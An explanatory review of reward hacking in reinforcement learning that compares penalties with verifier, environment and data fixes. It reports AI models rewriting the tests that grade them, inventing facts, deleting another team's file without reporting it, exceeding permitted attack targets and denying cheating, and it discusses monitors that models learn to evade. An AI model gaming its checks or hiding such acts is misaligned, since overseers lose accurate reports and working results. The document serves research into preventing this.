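# Alternatives to raising penalties for reward hacking in reinforcement learning

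## Reward hacking and the places where it can be corrected

Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning when an AI system earns a high reward in training without doing what its designers wanted. Such a system improves by trial and error and receives a number, the reward, for what it did. The designers have an intended objective, such as a clean house or a working program, but they cannot train on it directly, so they write a reward that measures it imperfectly. Training then increases that reward. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes reward hacking as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, and says developers of large language models have begun to encounter it as they use reinforcement learning for complex work such as writing software.

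The obvious response to reward hacking is to penalise it by subtracting reward when it appears and subtracting more if it persists. This sometimes works, but it can also suppress useful behaviour or push the system towards another way of cheating. Designers could instead change several other parts of the training process.

### How a system learns from reward

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, explains reinforcement learning with the example of a household robot putting away a mug. The robot receives positive reward for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in the sink, and negative reward for failures, such as breaking it. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. The environment consists of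 the task, everything the robot can act on, and the program that scores the robot. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task.

The same vocabulary covers language models. If the task is to repair a faulty program, a rollout consists of everything the model writes and every command it runs until it stops. A verifier, which may be a set of automatic tests or another AI model, then accepts the attempt if it meets the acceptance criterion, for example that all the tests pass. In the simplest arrangement, an accepted attempt earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0.

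Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used method for training language models. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

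### A robot that collects the same dirt ten times

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, imagine a vacuum cleaner scored by how much dirt it cleans up. It can score best by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. Adding numbers to their example makes it possible to compare remedies.

Suppose the designers give a cleaning robot a reward of 1 for every unit of dirt it collects. The house holds 30 units, the robot's bin holds 10, and the day is long enough for ten bin-loads. A robot that works as intended fills its bin three times, each time emptying it into a chute that takes the dirt out of the house. Its total reward is 30, and the house is clean with most of the day left.

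The exploit, or particular way of reward hacking, is to tip the full bin onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. Ten loads of 10 units earn a reward of 100. If the robot recycles a single load all day, the other 20 units stay on the floor, even though the robot's counter works correctly. The designers wanted dirt to leave the house but rewarded dirt entering the bin, and those two quantities agree only as long as dirt never comes back out.

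### Why training repeats an exploit

Suppose a robot trained with GRPO stumbles on this exploit in one of four rollouts and cleans honestly in the other three. The exploit earns a reward of 100 and each honest rollout earns 30, so the group average is 47.5. The exploit is 52.5 above the average, and each honest rollout is 17.5 below it. Training therefore makes recycling more likely and honest cleaning *less* likely, even though the robot did exactly what the designers wanted in the honest rollouts.

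The robot can discover the scheme gradually. If it spills one load by accident and sweeps it up again, it ends the day with 40 instead of 30. In a group with three honest days, that is 7.5 above the average of 32.5, whereas a full day of recycling is 52.5 above its group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both the same relative push, because each is about 1.73 standard deviations above its group's average. The next spill, or a second spill on the same day, has the same advantage over whatever the robot usually does.

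When all four rollouts earn the same reward, each one's difference from the average is zero, so the update favours none of them. This happens while all four are honest and earn 30, so an exploit that no rollout contains does no harm yet. It happens again once all four recycle dirt and earn 100. By then the policy has settled on the exploit, and the reward provides no signal to move it back. If an honest rollout turns up by chance, it scores below the group average and training discourages it.

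None of this requires the robot to understand its reward or intend to deceive. Training reinforces whatever scored well, including habits nobody thought about. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts a case that OpenAI described in April 2026. Models learned in training to mention creatures, developers used those models' outputs to train new ones, and the feedback loop left several models fixated on creatures.

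### Flawed rewards and unconstrained environments

Dharna and colleagues sort such failures into two groups. In one, the system exploits the training signal by satisfying the literal task but not its purpose. In their example, a robot is supposed to put everything in its place, but its reward measures only visible clutter, so it might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. OpenAI encountered a real case in 2016 with the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a trained system kept circling through three targets for points and never finished the race.

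The other group consists of systems that break the intended constraints of the training environment and do things their developers thought impossible. GenProg, which evolves bug fixes and does not use reinforcement learning, is an early example. Its developers tested it by comparing a program's output with the correct output in a stored file. GenProg deleted the file, and the test passed. The developers had left the file where GenProg could delete it, so it would be odd to blame the idea of comparing outputs.

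The distinction is useful because it points to two different repairs, but many exploits fit both groups, and Dharna and colleagues call their own categories "somewhat overlapping". The cleaning robot's reward, for example, is flawed because it counts collecting and ignores dumping. Its environment is also too loose because the bin opens anywhere in the house; if the bin opened only over the chute, the same reward would do no harm. The exploit requires both a reward that makes it worthwhile and an environment that permits it.

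The distinction is even less clear in software, because the scoring program usually sits inside the environment. When a model edits the tests that grade it, one engineer may report a bad measurement and another a missing file permission, and both are right. The label matters less than whether the designers can change the measurement or the environment more easily and completely. For the cleaning robot, that depends on whether bins or rewards are easier to redesign.

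### How often released models do it

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, announced a public set of safety tests that includes one for reward hacking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that an agent can complete each task in that test either honestly or by breaking a declared rule, such as by shipping insecure code or harming third parties through a shared service. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

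Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the public record of the results, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%. Faisal attributes the highest rate to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as does Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
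| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each | Faisal |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% | Faisal |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Faisal |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% | Faisal |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Faisal |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

The ranking of the best models means little. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, so in a scenario with a single variant, one cheating run moves a model's score by 0.8 points. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by this noise. Similar gaps appear between models from the same company, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Gemini 4 models, or Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which suggests that developers can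 build capable agents without a high rate of cheating. The scores don't show what the developers did differently. Faisal points out that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

An average over 25 scenarios doesn't show how much the results vary between them. Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests in 6 of 44 runs. In a hacking exercise, it had permission to attack only a declared set of computers. It stayed within that set in all 5 runs where the exercise could be solved there, but went outside it in 4 of the 5 runs where the only solution lay elsewhere. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the difference suggests that cheating depends on whether a task can be solved without it, which designers can control.

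Cheating rates vary between tests. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the rates were 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Opus 5.5's rate there is more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offers agents shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate them, found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the British government's AI Security Institute caught all five models it examined cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. Each test measures cheating only on its own set of opportunities to cheat. The tests also examine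 finished models, after any steps their developers took to discourage cheating, so they don't directly measure how often exploits occur during training.

Reward hacking can also spread beyond the task where a model learned it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* covers an Anthropic experiment in which it led to deception and sabotage. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses a later Anthropic study, which found that it spread mainly to other graded tasks.

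### Where a correction can act

An instruction in the prompt is the easiest correction to try. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that a line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the tendency effectively. But instructions sometimes have no effect. On one task for which MIRI tabulates results, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Anyone who wants to remove the behaviour, rather than discourage it on one task, has to look at training.

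In reinforcement learning, each rollout passes through the same steps. The system acts, the verifier observes part of what it did and accepts or rejects the attempt, the attempt receives a reward, and the training method adjusts the policy. Designers can intervene at any of these steps. In the earlier example, a language model has to repair a program and instead rewrites the tests so that they pass.

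A verifier that receives only the test results cannot distinguish a real fix to the program from a rewritten test. The designers can give the verifier more information, such as a record of the files the model changed. They can count an attempt as a success only if the program also passes tests the model could not access. Or they can lock the test files, which fixes the environment without changing the reward.

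Designers can also change what they reward, so that the reward follows the intended objective more closely. But Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, across all possible policies, every nontrivial, imperfect proxy for the true objective can be hacked. Designers can instead keep the scoring the same and change how the system learns from the reward. They might drop suspicious attempts from the training update, which is called screening, or change the instructions that accompany the task during training, so that the model learns something different from the same score.

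Under a penalty, the model can still edit the tests, the acceptance criterion still counts the edited version as a success, and success still earns reward. The designers add a monitor that flags attempts it classifies as suspect, and they subtract or withhold reward from those attempts. The outcome then depends on which attempts the monitor flags and on how the deduction compares with the reward from the exploit. The cleaning robot, for example, earns 70 more reward a day by recycling dirt than by cleaning as intended.

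## How a penalty works and when a larger one helps

If a monitor caught the cleaning robot every time it recycled dirt and never flagged honest cleaning, any penalty above 70 would make honest cleaning the better choice. Real monitors miss some exploits and flag some honest work. These errors determine how large the penalty has to be, and on some tasks they mean that no penalty works, whatever its size.

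### The range of penalties that work

A one-step model, constructed here as an illustration and not taken from the literature, shows why. Given a task, a system can use an exploit, make an honest attempt or give up. Passing the verifier earns a reward of R. The exploit always passes, and the monitor flags it with probability q (the monitor's recall). An honest attempt passes with probability s, and the monitor wrongly flags it with probability f. Each flag incurs a penalty of L. Giving up earns 0 and is never flagged.

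On average the exploit is worth R − qL and the honest attempt is worth sR − fL. The honest attempt is worth more when (q − f)L is greater than (1 − s)R. If q is above f, that means:

L > (1 − s)R / (q − f)

The top of the fraction is the reward the system gives up by being honest, and the bottom is how much more often the monitor flags exploits than honest work. If the monitor flags both equally often, the penalty doesn't change the gap in expected reward between them. If it flags honest work more often, raising the penalty makes the exploit relatively more attractive.

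There is also an upper limit, because an honest attempt has to be worth more than giving up:

L < sR / f

A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if f is smaller than s times q. Suppose R is 1, and the monitor catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. The table gives the average value of each choice on a task where honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and on a harder one where they succeed 5% of the time. Giving up is always worth 0.

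| Penalty L | Exploit | Honest attempt, s = 0.2 | Honest attempt, s = 0.05 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −3.00 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

On the easier task, any penalty between 1.07 and 4 makes honesty the best choice. On the harder task, honesty beats the exploit only if the penalty is above 1.27 and beats giving up only if it is below 1, so no penalty makes honesty the best choice. Instead, the system's best choice switches from the exploit to giving up when the penalty reaches 1.25.

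A more accurate monitor can help when a larger penalty can't. If the false-positive rate on the harder task drops from 5% to 1%, any penalty between 1.20 and 5 works. Raising recall to 100% while leaving the false-positive rate at 5% isn't enough, because the upper and lower limits on the penalty are then both 1. False positives matter this much because honest attempts rarely succeed on this task, so a few mistaken penalties cancel most of the reward from those that do.

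The cleaning robot is an easier case. A day of honest cleaning reliably earns 30% of what the exploit earns, so with the same monitor, any penalty between about 93 and 600 would work.

The formula assumes that the system decides whether to cheat before it knows whether an honest attempt will succeed. A language model often finds out partway through, when it has tried several repairs and the tests still fail. Its chance of honest success is then close to zero, and setting s to 0 raises the minimum penalty to 1.33. On the easier task, a penalty of 1.1 would therefore discourage a model from cheating at the outset, but a model that had tried honestly and got stuck would still gain by cheating.

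Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar condition for verifiers that make mistakes. In their model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends on how often the verifier accepts correct answers minus how often it accepts incorrect ones. If the difference is positive, correct answers eventually take over, and the errors mainly slow this down. If it is negative, incorrect answers take over. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial verifier errors, and accuracy switched from improving to deteriorating where the difference crossed zero. In their analysis, training can only reinforce correct answers that sometimes occur. This limit also applies to penalties, which may eliminate an exploit on a task the model never solves but won't produce a solution.

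### What GRPO does to a large penalty

The one-step model compares average rewards. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation changes the effect of a larger penalty.

For example, a group might contain four attempts at the same task. One honest attempt succeeds and scores 1, and two honest attempts fail and score 0. In the fourth, the model edits the tests but still fails and is flagged, so the attempt scores −L. The table shows how far each score is from the group's average after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

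| Penalty L | Honest success | Honest failures | Flagged attempt | Gap between success and failure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.00 | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.39 | −1.69 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.50 | −1.72 | 0.22 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 strengthens the push against the flagged attempt by only about a fifth, because no attempt in a group of four can be more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average. The gap between success and failure shrinks by 84%, and the system learns to do the task from that gap. At a penalty of 10, GRPO reinforces the two failures nearly as strongly as the success because they avoided a flag. Some versions of GRPO, including the one that *SPPO* (2026) analyses, use a slightly larger estimate of the standard deviation. With that estimate, the gap falls from 1.22 to 0.19.

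When a group has only two attempts, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation preserves only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Once the penalty is large enough to put the exploit's reward below the other attempt's, increasing it further has no effect.

The same thing happens in a larger group when all the other attempts tie. If the cleaning robot recycles dirt on one day and cleans honestly on three, an unflagged exploit scores 1.73 standard deviations above the average. A flagged one scores 1.73 below it, whether the penalty is 71 or 7,000. Ignoring false positives, training discourages exploits on balance if the monitor catches 80% of them, but encourages them if it catches 40%, however large the penalty. Designers therefore can't make up for poor recall in these groups by raising L, although they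 could in the one-step model.

Another option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that does this. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to do so when rewards can take more than two values, which is that the division makes rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 almost indistinguishable from rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its test, training without the division improved faster and reached higher peak rewards. The same reason applies when a penalty adds another reward value to pass and fail.

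Without the division, the gap between success and failure in the example stays at 1 whatever the penalty. But at a penalty of 10, the flagged attempt is 7.75 below the average and the success only 3.25 above it, so the flagged attempt still has the largest effect on the update. Training software often caps the size of each update, which shrinks the part that reinforces success along with the rest. *The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) finds a related problem with penalties for long answers. When designers add the penalty to the reward before GRPO normalises it, the penalty no longer has the weight they chose, and its effect is weakest on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

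### Exploits that pay no more than correct answers

If honest attempts always succeed, s is 1 and the exploit earns no more reward than an honest attempt, so the minimum penalty in the one-step model is zero. One might then expect training without a penalty to leave the balance between exploits and honest attempts unchanged.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* why a larger penalty often doesn't help. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check determines the reward.) They study a verifier that gives a reward of 1 to every response it accepts, including some that are wrong. Training increases the total probability of acceptance, but the reward doesn't favour correct responses over wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

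The simplest example has one correct response, one exploit and one response that the verifier rejects. The policy has an adjustable number for each, and a higher number makes that response more likely. Suppose the correct response has a probability of 20%, and the exploit and the rejected response have 40% each. Training raises the numbers for the two accepted responses in proportion to their current probabilities, so the exploit's number rises twice as fast. The ratio of exploits to correct responses therefore grows. It would shrink if the exploit had started out rarer than the correct response.

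In a neural network the responses share parameters, so making one more likely can also make others more likely. Let e, c and r be the directions in which the parameters would have to move to make exploits, correct responses and rejected responses more likely, and let h be the exploits' share of accepted responses. Moya and colleagues prove that this share grows when:

(e − c) · (c − r) + h|e − c|² > 0

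The first term is positive when a change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also tends to favour exploits over correct responses. When it is negative, it holds exploits back. The second term is never negative, and if the directions stay fixed, it grows with the exploits' share, so exploits can reinforce their own growth.

In a small simulation, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of responses. Correctness improved when exploits began as 10% of the accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and fell throughout when they began at 50%. So with shared parameters, exploits can displace correct responses even when they start out less common.

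Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to a rule. The correct output had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of the model's responses to test prompts were correct and 39.1% were exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

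The researchers then added audits that revealed whether an accepted response was correct. One version of their correction pushed the policy away from the exploits that the audits found, much like a penalty. It gave each detected exploit more weight when audits were rarer, so an exploit counted four times as much when they audited a quarter of accepted responses as when they audited all of them. This corresponds to raising L as q falls so that qL stays the same. The correction produced 98.4% correct responses with every accepted response audited and 96.1% with a quarter audited.

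Moya and colleagues applied their correction after GRPO had calculated its own update, so it never passed through the normalisation that weakens large penalties. They scaled the correction to match the size of that update or a set minimum, whichever was larger. Those results therefore don't show that multiplying a penalty inside GRPO would work. Another version removed any part of the correction that would have slowed the growth in acceptance. It reached 85.0% correctness by round 5, compared with 65.6% for the simpler version, but did no better by the end.

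A penalty depends on a monitor with information that the verifier lacks, and the audits supplied it. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor can't be guaranteed to tell exploits from correct responses if it has only the prompts, the responses and the verifier's decisions, with no other information about what makes a response correct. Collecting more decisions from the same verifier doesn't help.

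### Countdown-Code, the best case for penalties

Penalties work well when the monitor has that knowledge. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a test environment around an arithmetic game. A model receives several numbers and a target, and must write an expression that reaches the target using each number exactly once. It gets two Python files, one containing the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other containing the test that checks the answer. The model returns both files.

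The model can therefore pass without solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach or rewriting the test to accept anything. Training normally rewards a model for passing the returned test and adds a basic reward for formatting. The researchers also check the expression against the original puzzle and call the result the true reward. An attempt that passes the returned test but fails the original puzzle is a hack.

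Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then trained models to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those were hacks, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. This was enough to change how several models behaved in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't hacked before, started with almost no hacking and ended up hacking in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its most likely output. Its hack was almost always to rewrite the test, and its true reward fell as it hacked more.

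Khalifa and colleagues tested their remedies on this model. Under the penalty, an honest success earned 1, a failure earned 0 and a hack earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. True reward recovered and kept improving throughout training.

The prompting remedies reduced hacking faster but did more damage to the model's ability to solve puzzles:

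- A mild instruction not to modify the test left the true reward at about 40%.
- A stricter instruction, which warned that any attempt to bypass the checks would invalidate the solution, drove the true reward to zero.
- Inoculation prompting, which tells the model about the loophole during training and removes that text afterwards, nearly eliminated hacking once the text was gone. True reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

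Removing the hacks from the o4-mini data before the model learned from it worked best. Hacking stayed near zero through the same reinforcement learning, and true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. Filtering requires checking every training solution against the original puzzle, but only once. In a separate experiment with three smaller models and 2,000 training examples, more hacks in the data led to earlier hacking. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hacking rate levelled off at about 0.19 when 5% of the examples were hacks, and between 0.45 and 0.52 when 10% or 20% were. Filtering can't stop a model from discovering an exploit on its own, as two of the original eight models did.

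The penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tasks. The researchers tested the model on HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, two collections of coding problems where it could cheat by writing the expected answers to visible tests into its code. Another AI model judged what share of the solutions that passed those tests had cheated. Larger penalties lowered this share on both collections. On HumanEval it fell from 0.38 to 0.15, still above the 0.03 measured before any of this training, and on LeetCodeDataset it started at 0.14 and ended at 0.03. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial, so small differences deserve some caution.

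The penalty had an unusually good detector. It applied exactly when an attempt passed the returned test but failed the original puzzle, so the researchers defined it using the true answer. They argue that designers wouldn't need the true answer in practice, because every hack in this environment requires a forbidden file edit that a simple comparison would reveal. In the one-step model, q is 1 and f is 0. Few tasks allow such a detector, and in those that do, designers could often make the test file read-only instead.

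With perfect detection, the one-step model predicts that honest attempts earn more reward on average than hacking when p is greater than 1 − s. A penalty of 0.25 would work only where honest attempts succeed more than 75% of the time, while a penalty of 0.75 would work wherever they succeed more than 25% of the time. This fits the finding that larger penalties did better. It also suggests that a fixed penalty becomes more effective as the model being trained gets better at the puzzles.

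None of the three penalties removed the whole reward for hacking. A model that failed to solve a problem honestly could still earn at least 0.25 by rewriting the test, compared with 0 for admitting failure, which may explain some of the hacking that remained. At p = 1, the reward for passing would equal the true reward. *Countdown-Code* is good evidence for withholding more of the reward from a hack, but it didn't test deductions that push the score far below zero, where GRPO's normalisation causes the most problems.

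A strong penalty can work with an imperfect monitor. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an accurate monitor that reads a coding model's internal states, and the penalties cut the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%.

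## What a penalty can cost: lost benefits and displaced exploits

Penalties made hacking much rarer in the experiments by Khalifa and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues. That helps only if the system also does more of what its designers wanted. Khalifa and colleagues could tell whether it did, because they checked every answer against the original puzzle. Designers who know only that their monitor raises fewer flags can't rule out two worse explanations for the drop.

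A penalty can cause a *lost benefit*, where legitimate behaviour disappears together with the exploit, either because it resembles the exploit or because the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. It can also cause *displacement*, where the flagged form of an exploit becomes rarer but the intended objective doesn't improve, because the system now earns its reward through a different exploit or through a form of the same one that the monitor doesn't flag.

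### The cleaning robot under two penalties

Suppose the designers want to stop the cleaning robot from dumping dirt and collecting it again. They install a sensor that detects each time the robot empties its bin, but not where the dirt goes, and subtract a penalty every time.

Each emptying makes room for another 10 units, worth a reward of 10. If the penalty is below 10, emptying still increases the total reward, and the robot can do it most often by recycling. At a penalty of 9, a day of recycling earns 19, which is 100 for ten loads minus 81 for nine emptyings. Collecting the 30 units without dumping any back on the floor earns only 12, even if the robot skips its last trip to the chute. If the penalty is above 10, emptying always reduces the total reward, so the robot fills its bin once, earns 10 and stops, leaving 20 units on the floor. No penalty of this kind makes proper cleaning the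 best choice, because the sensor can't distinguish emptying into the chute from emptying onto the carpet.

A better sensor might also register where the robot empties its dirt, so that the designers can subtract 1,000 for tipping it onto the floor and nothing for using the chute. That ends the recycling, but suppose the house also has ten plant pots, each with 10 units of soil, and the robot's counter treats soil as dirt. The robot can knock over the pots, collect the soil and empty it down the chute. If it fills all ten loads this way, it earns as much as it did by recycling, and the original dirt stays where it was.

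| What the robot does | Times it tips dirt onto the floor | Reward before penalties | Original dirt out of the house |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recycles one load all day | 9 | 100 | 0 |
| Stops with a full bin | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Empties the plant pots | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cleans as intended | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The full bin is a lost benefit and the plant pots are displacement, but both get the same perfect score as honest cleaning if only tippings are counted. The penalty can also make displacement more attractive. In the earlier penalty model, an exploit that the monitor never flags keeps its whole reward however large the penalty is, while each mistaken flag reduces the reward for honest work.

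Dharna and colleagues describe a series of exploits by agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The playground originally had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for going outside it. The agents then learned some strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as blocking doorways, but the hiders also learned to push ramps out through the walls, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes. The case shows that closing one exploit leaves the others available, but not that the penalty caused the later exploits, because the researchers changed the environment and the reward together.

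### Measuring the intended objective separately

To tell whether a penalty removed an exploit or only displaced it, designers have to measure the intended objective with something other than the monitor or the reward. The cleaning robot's designers could inspect the house at the end of each day. A scale under the chute would be a poor substitute, because it would record 100 units on the day the robot emptied the plant pots, more than three times the dirt in the house.

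The measurement also has to stay out of training. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a game in which an agent earns points for creating or removing patterns of living cells on a grid. The agent neither gains nor loses points for damaging other patterns nearby. A separate safety score compares the condition of those patterns with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for evaluation. They point out that they could easily train an agent to protect the patterns by penalising exactly the damage they measure, but a good score would then show only that the agent had learned to avoid that particular damage, and real tasks have more possible side effects than anyone can list.

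A penalty for side effects can also discourage beneficial actions. For example, a system driving a car might treat the outcome of doing nothing from now on as the harmless baseline. The penalty would then be lowest if the system let go of the wheel, which would cause an accident.

Measuring the intended objective also requires a comparison. If a penalty ends the hacking and the system solves 15% of its problems, the designers need to know whether it would have solved 15% or 30% without the exploit. If they can close the exploit in a copy of the environment, they can train a second system there and compare the two.

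### Agents that stopped attempting the task

*Sensor to Pixels* (2026) describes a clear case of a heavier penalty ending useful behaviour. A swarm of robots learned to gather in one place, with a penalty when a robot lost contact with a neighbour. The researchers trained the swarm for 150 million steps at each of three penalty sizes, 0, 0.5 (their standard setting) and 1. Without a penalty, the robots gathered quickly and ignored lost connections, but the larger swarm of 20 robots succeeded much less often. At a penalty of 1, every robot stayed still, so none lost a neighbour by moving, but the swarm never gathered.

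The range between a penalty that is too small and one that is too large may be narrow. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports a test on a simulated running task called Ant-Circle. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the agent earned reward but massively violated the constraints. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward.

*Imagined Potential Games* (2024) describes both failures in a robot that has to cross a narrow hallway, sometimes backing up to let others pass. When the penalty for collisions was too high, the robot kept so far from the walls that it wouldn't enter the hallway. When the penalty was too low, it collided to avoid the negative rewards that built up while it moved backwards. The researchers fixed this by guaranteeing the robot a small positive reward for as long as it kept going.

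None of these penalties targeted reward hacking, but like the penalty on emptying the robot's bin, they made stopping work the safest way to avoid being penalised. *RLVP* (2026) isolates this effect in agents that must finish a task without breaking rules. Training with a penalty and no reward for finishing reduced task success to zero on every random seed. Training with only the reward for finishing solved the tasks but left many violations. The version that did well on both task success and compliance kept the reward for finishing and added a penalty, credit for following the rules and demonstrations of compliant behaviour. This supports using penalties as one part of a reward, as long as the system still gets more reward for working than for doing nothing.

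### A small language model in three environments

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied both problems by training Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 attempts at each task. They repeated every condition with ten random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. The model found the exploits during training, without any prompt or earlier training that encouraged it to cheat.

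- In the coding environment, the model solved medium and hard programming problems. It earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The exploit was to replace the function that ran the tests.
- In the medical environment, patients asked questions that suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion.
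- In the biography environment, the model wrote a paragraph about a historical figure and earned reward for detail, accuracy and quality. Detail counted double, and the model learned to invent facts.

The researchers also trained the model in versions without these loopholes. They measured coding ability with the loophole closed, and medical ability on questions without a suggested diagnosis, so hacking couldn't raise either score.

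The measure for biographies was weaker. It added up the scores for detail, accuracy and quality with equal weights, adjusted for overly simple writing. Training without a monitor raised this total from 0.96 to 1.46, even though accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The best monitored model reached an accuracy of 0.32, but its total was only 1.25. A designer who looked only at the total would have preferred the unmonitored model, which made things up. An independent measure can therefore also hide displacement if gains on one part offset losses on another.

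### Why random errors did less harm than realistic ones

Wong and colleagues tested two realistic monitors in the coding environment. A probe, which is a small classifier, read the model's internal activations, and a judge, which is a larger language model, read the answer. Each flag reduced the model's reward by 3, the same amount it received for passing the tests. Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

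The researchers then simulated monitors by reversing a random share of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and improved performance at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Because the simulated monitors' errors were random, the model had no pattern to learn. A realistic monitor tends to repeat its mistakes, so training can favour the hacks it misses.

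Average rewards explain part of the result. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with the 90% accurate monitor, a hack earned an average of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. A successful hack received 3.5 for passing and compiling, and lost 3 in the 90% of cases where the monitor caught it. An honest attempt received 0.5 for compiling and another 3 if it solved the problem. At the point where hacking usually began, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time, which added an average of 1.05. They lost 3 in the 10% of cases where the monitor flagged them by mistake.

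The same arithmetic can be extended to the other monitors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Hacks flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
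| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The probe caught too few hacks for a penalty of 3 to make honesty earn more reward than hacking. With the judge, the two earned nearly the same average reward at first, but the judge became less accurate during training, and hacking then earned more. Average rewards can't explain why the 70% accurate monitor did no worse than the realistic ones, since hacking earned more than twice as much as honesty with that monitor. The randomness of its errors seems to have mattered as well.

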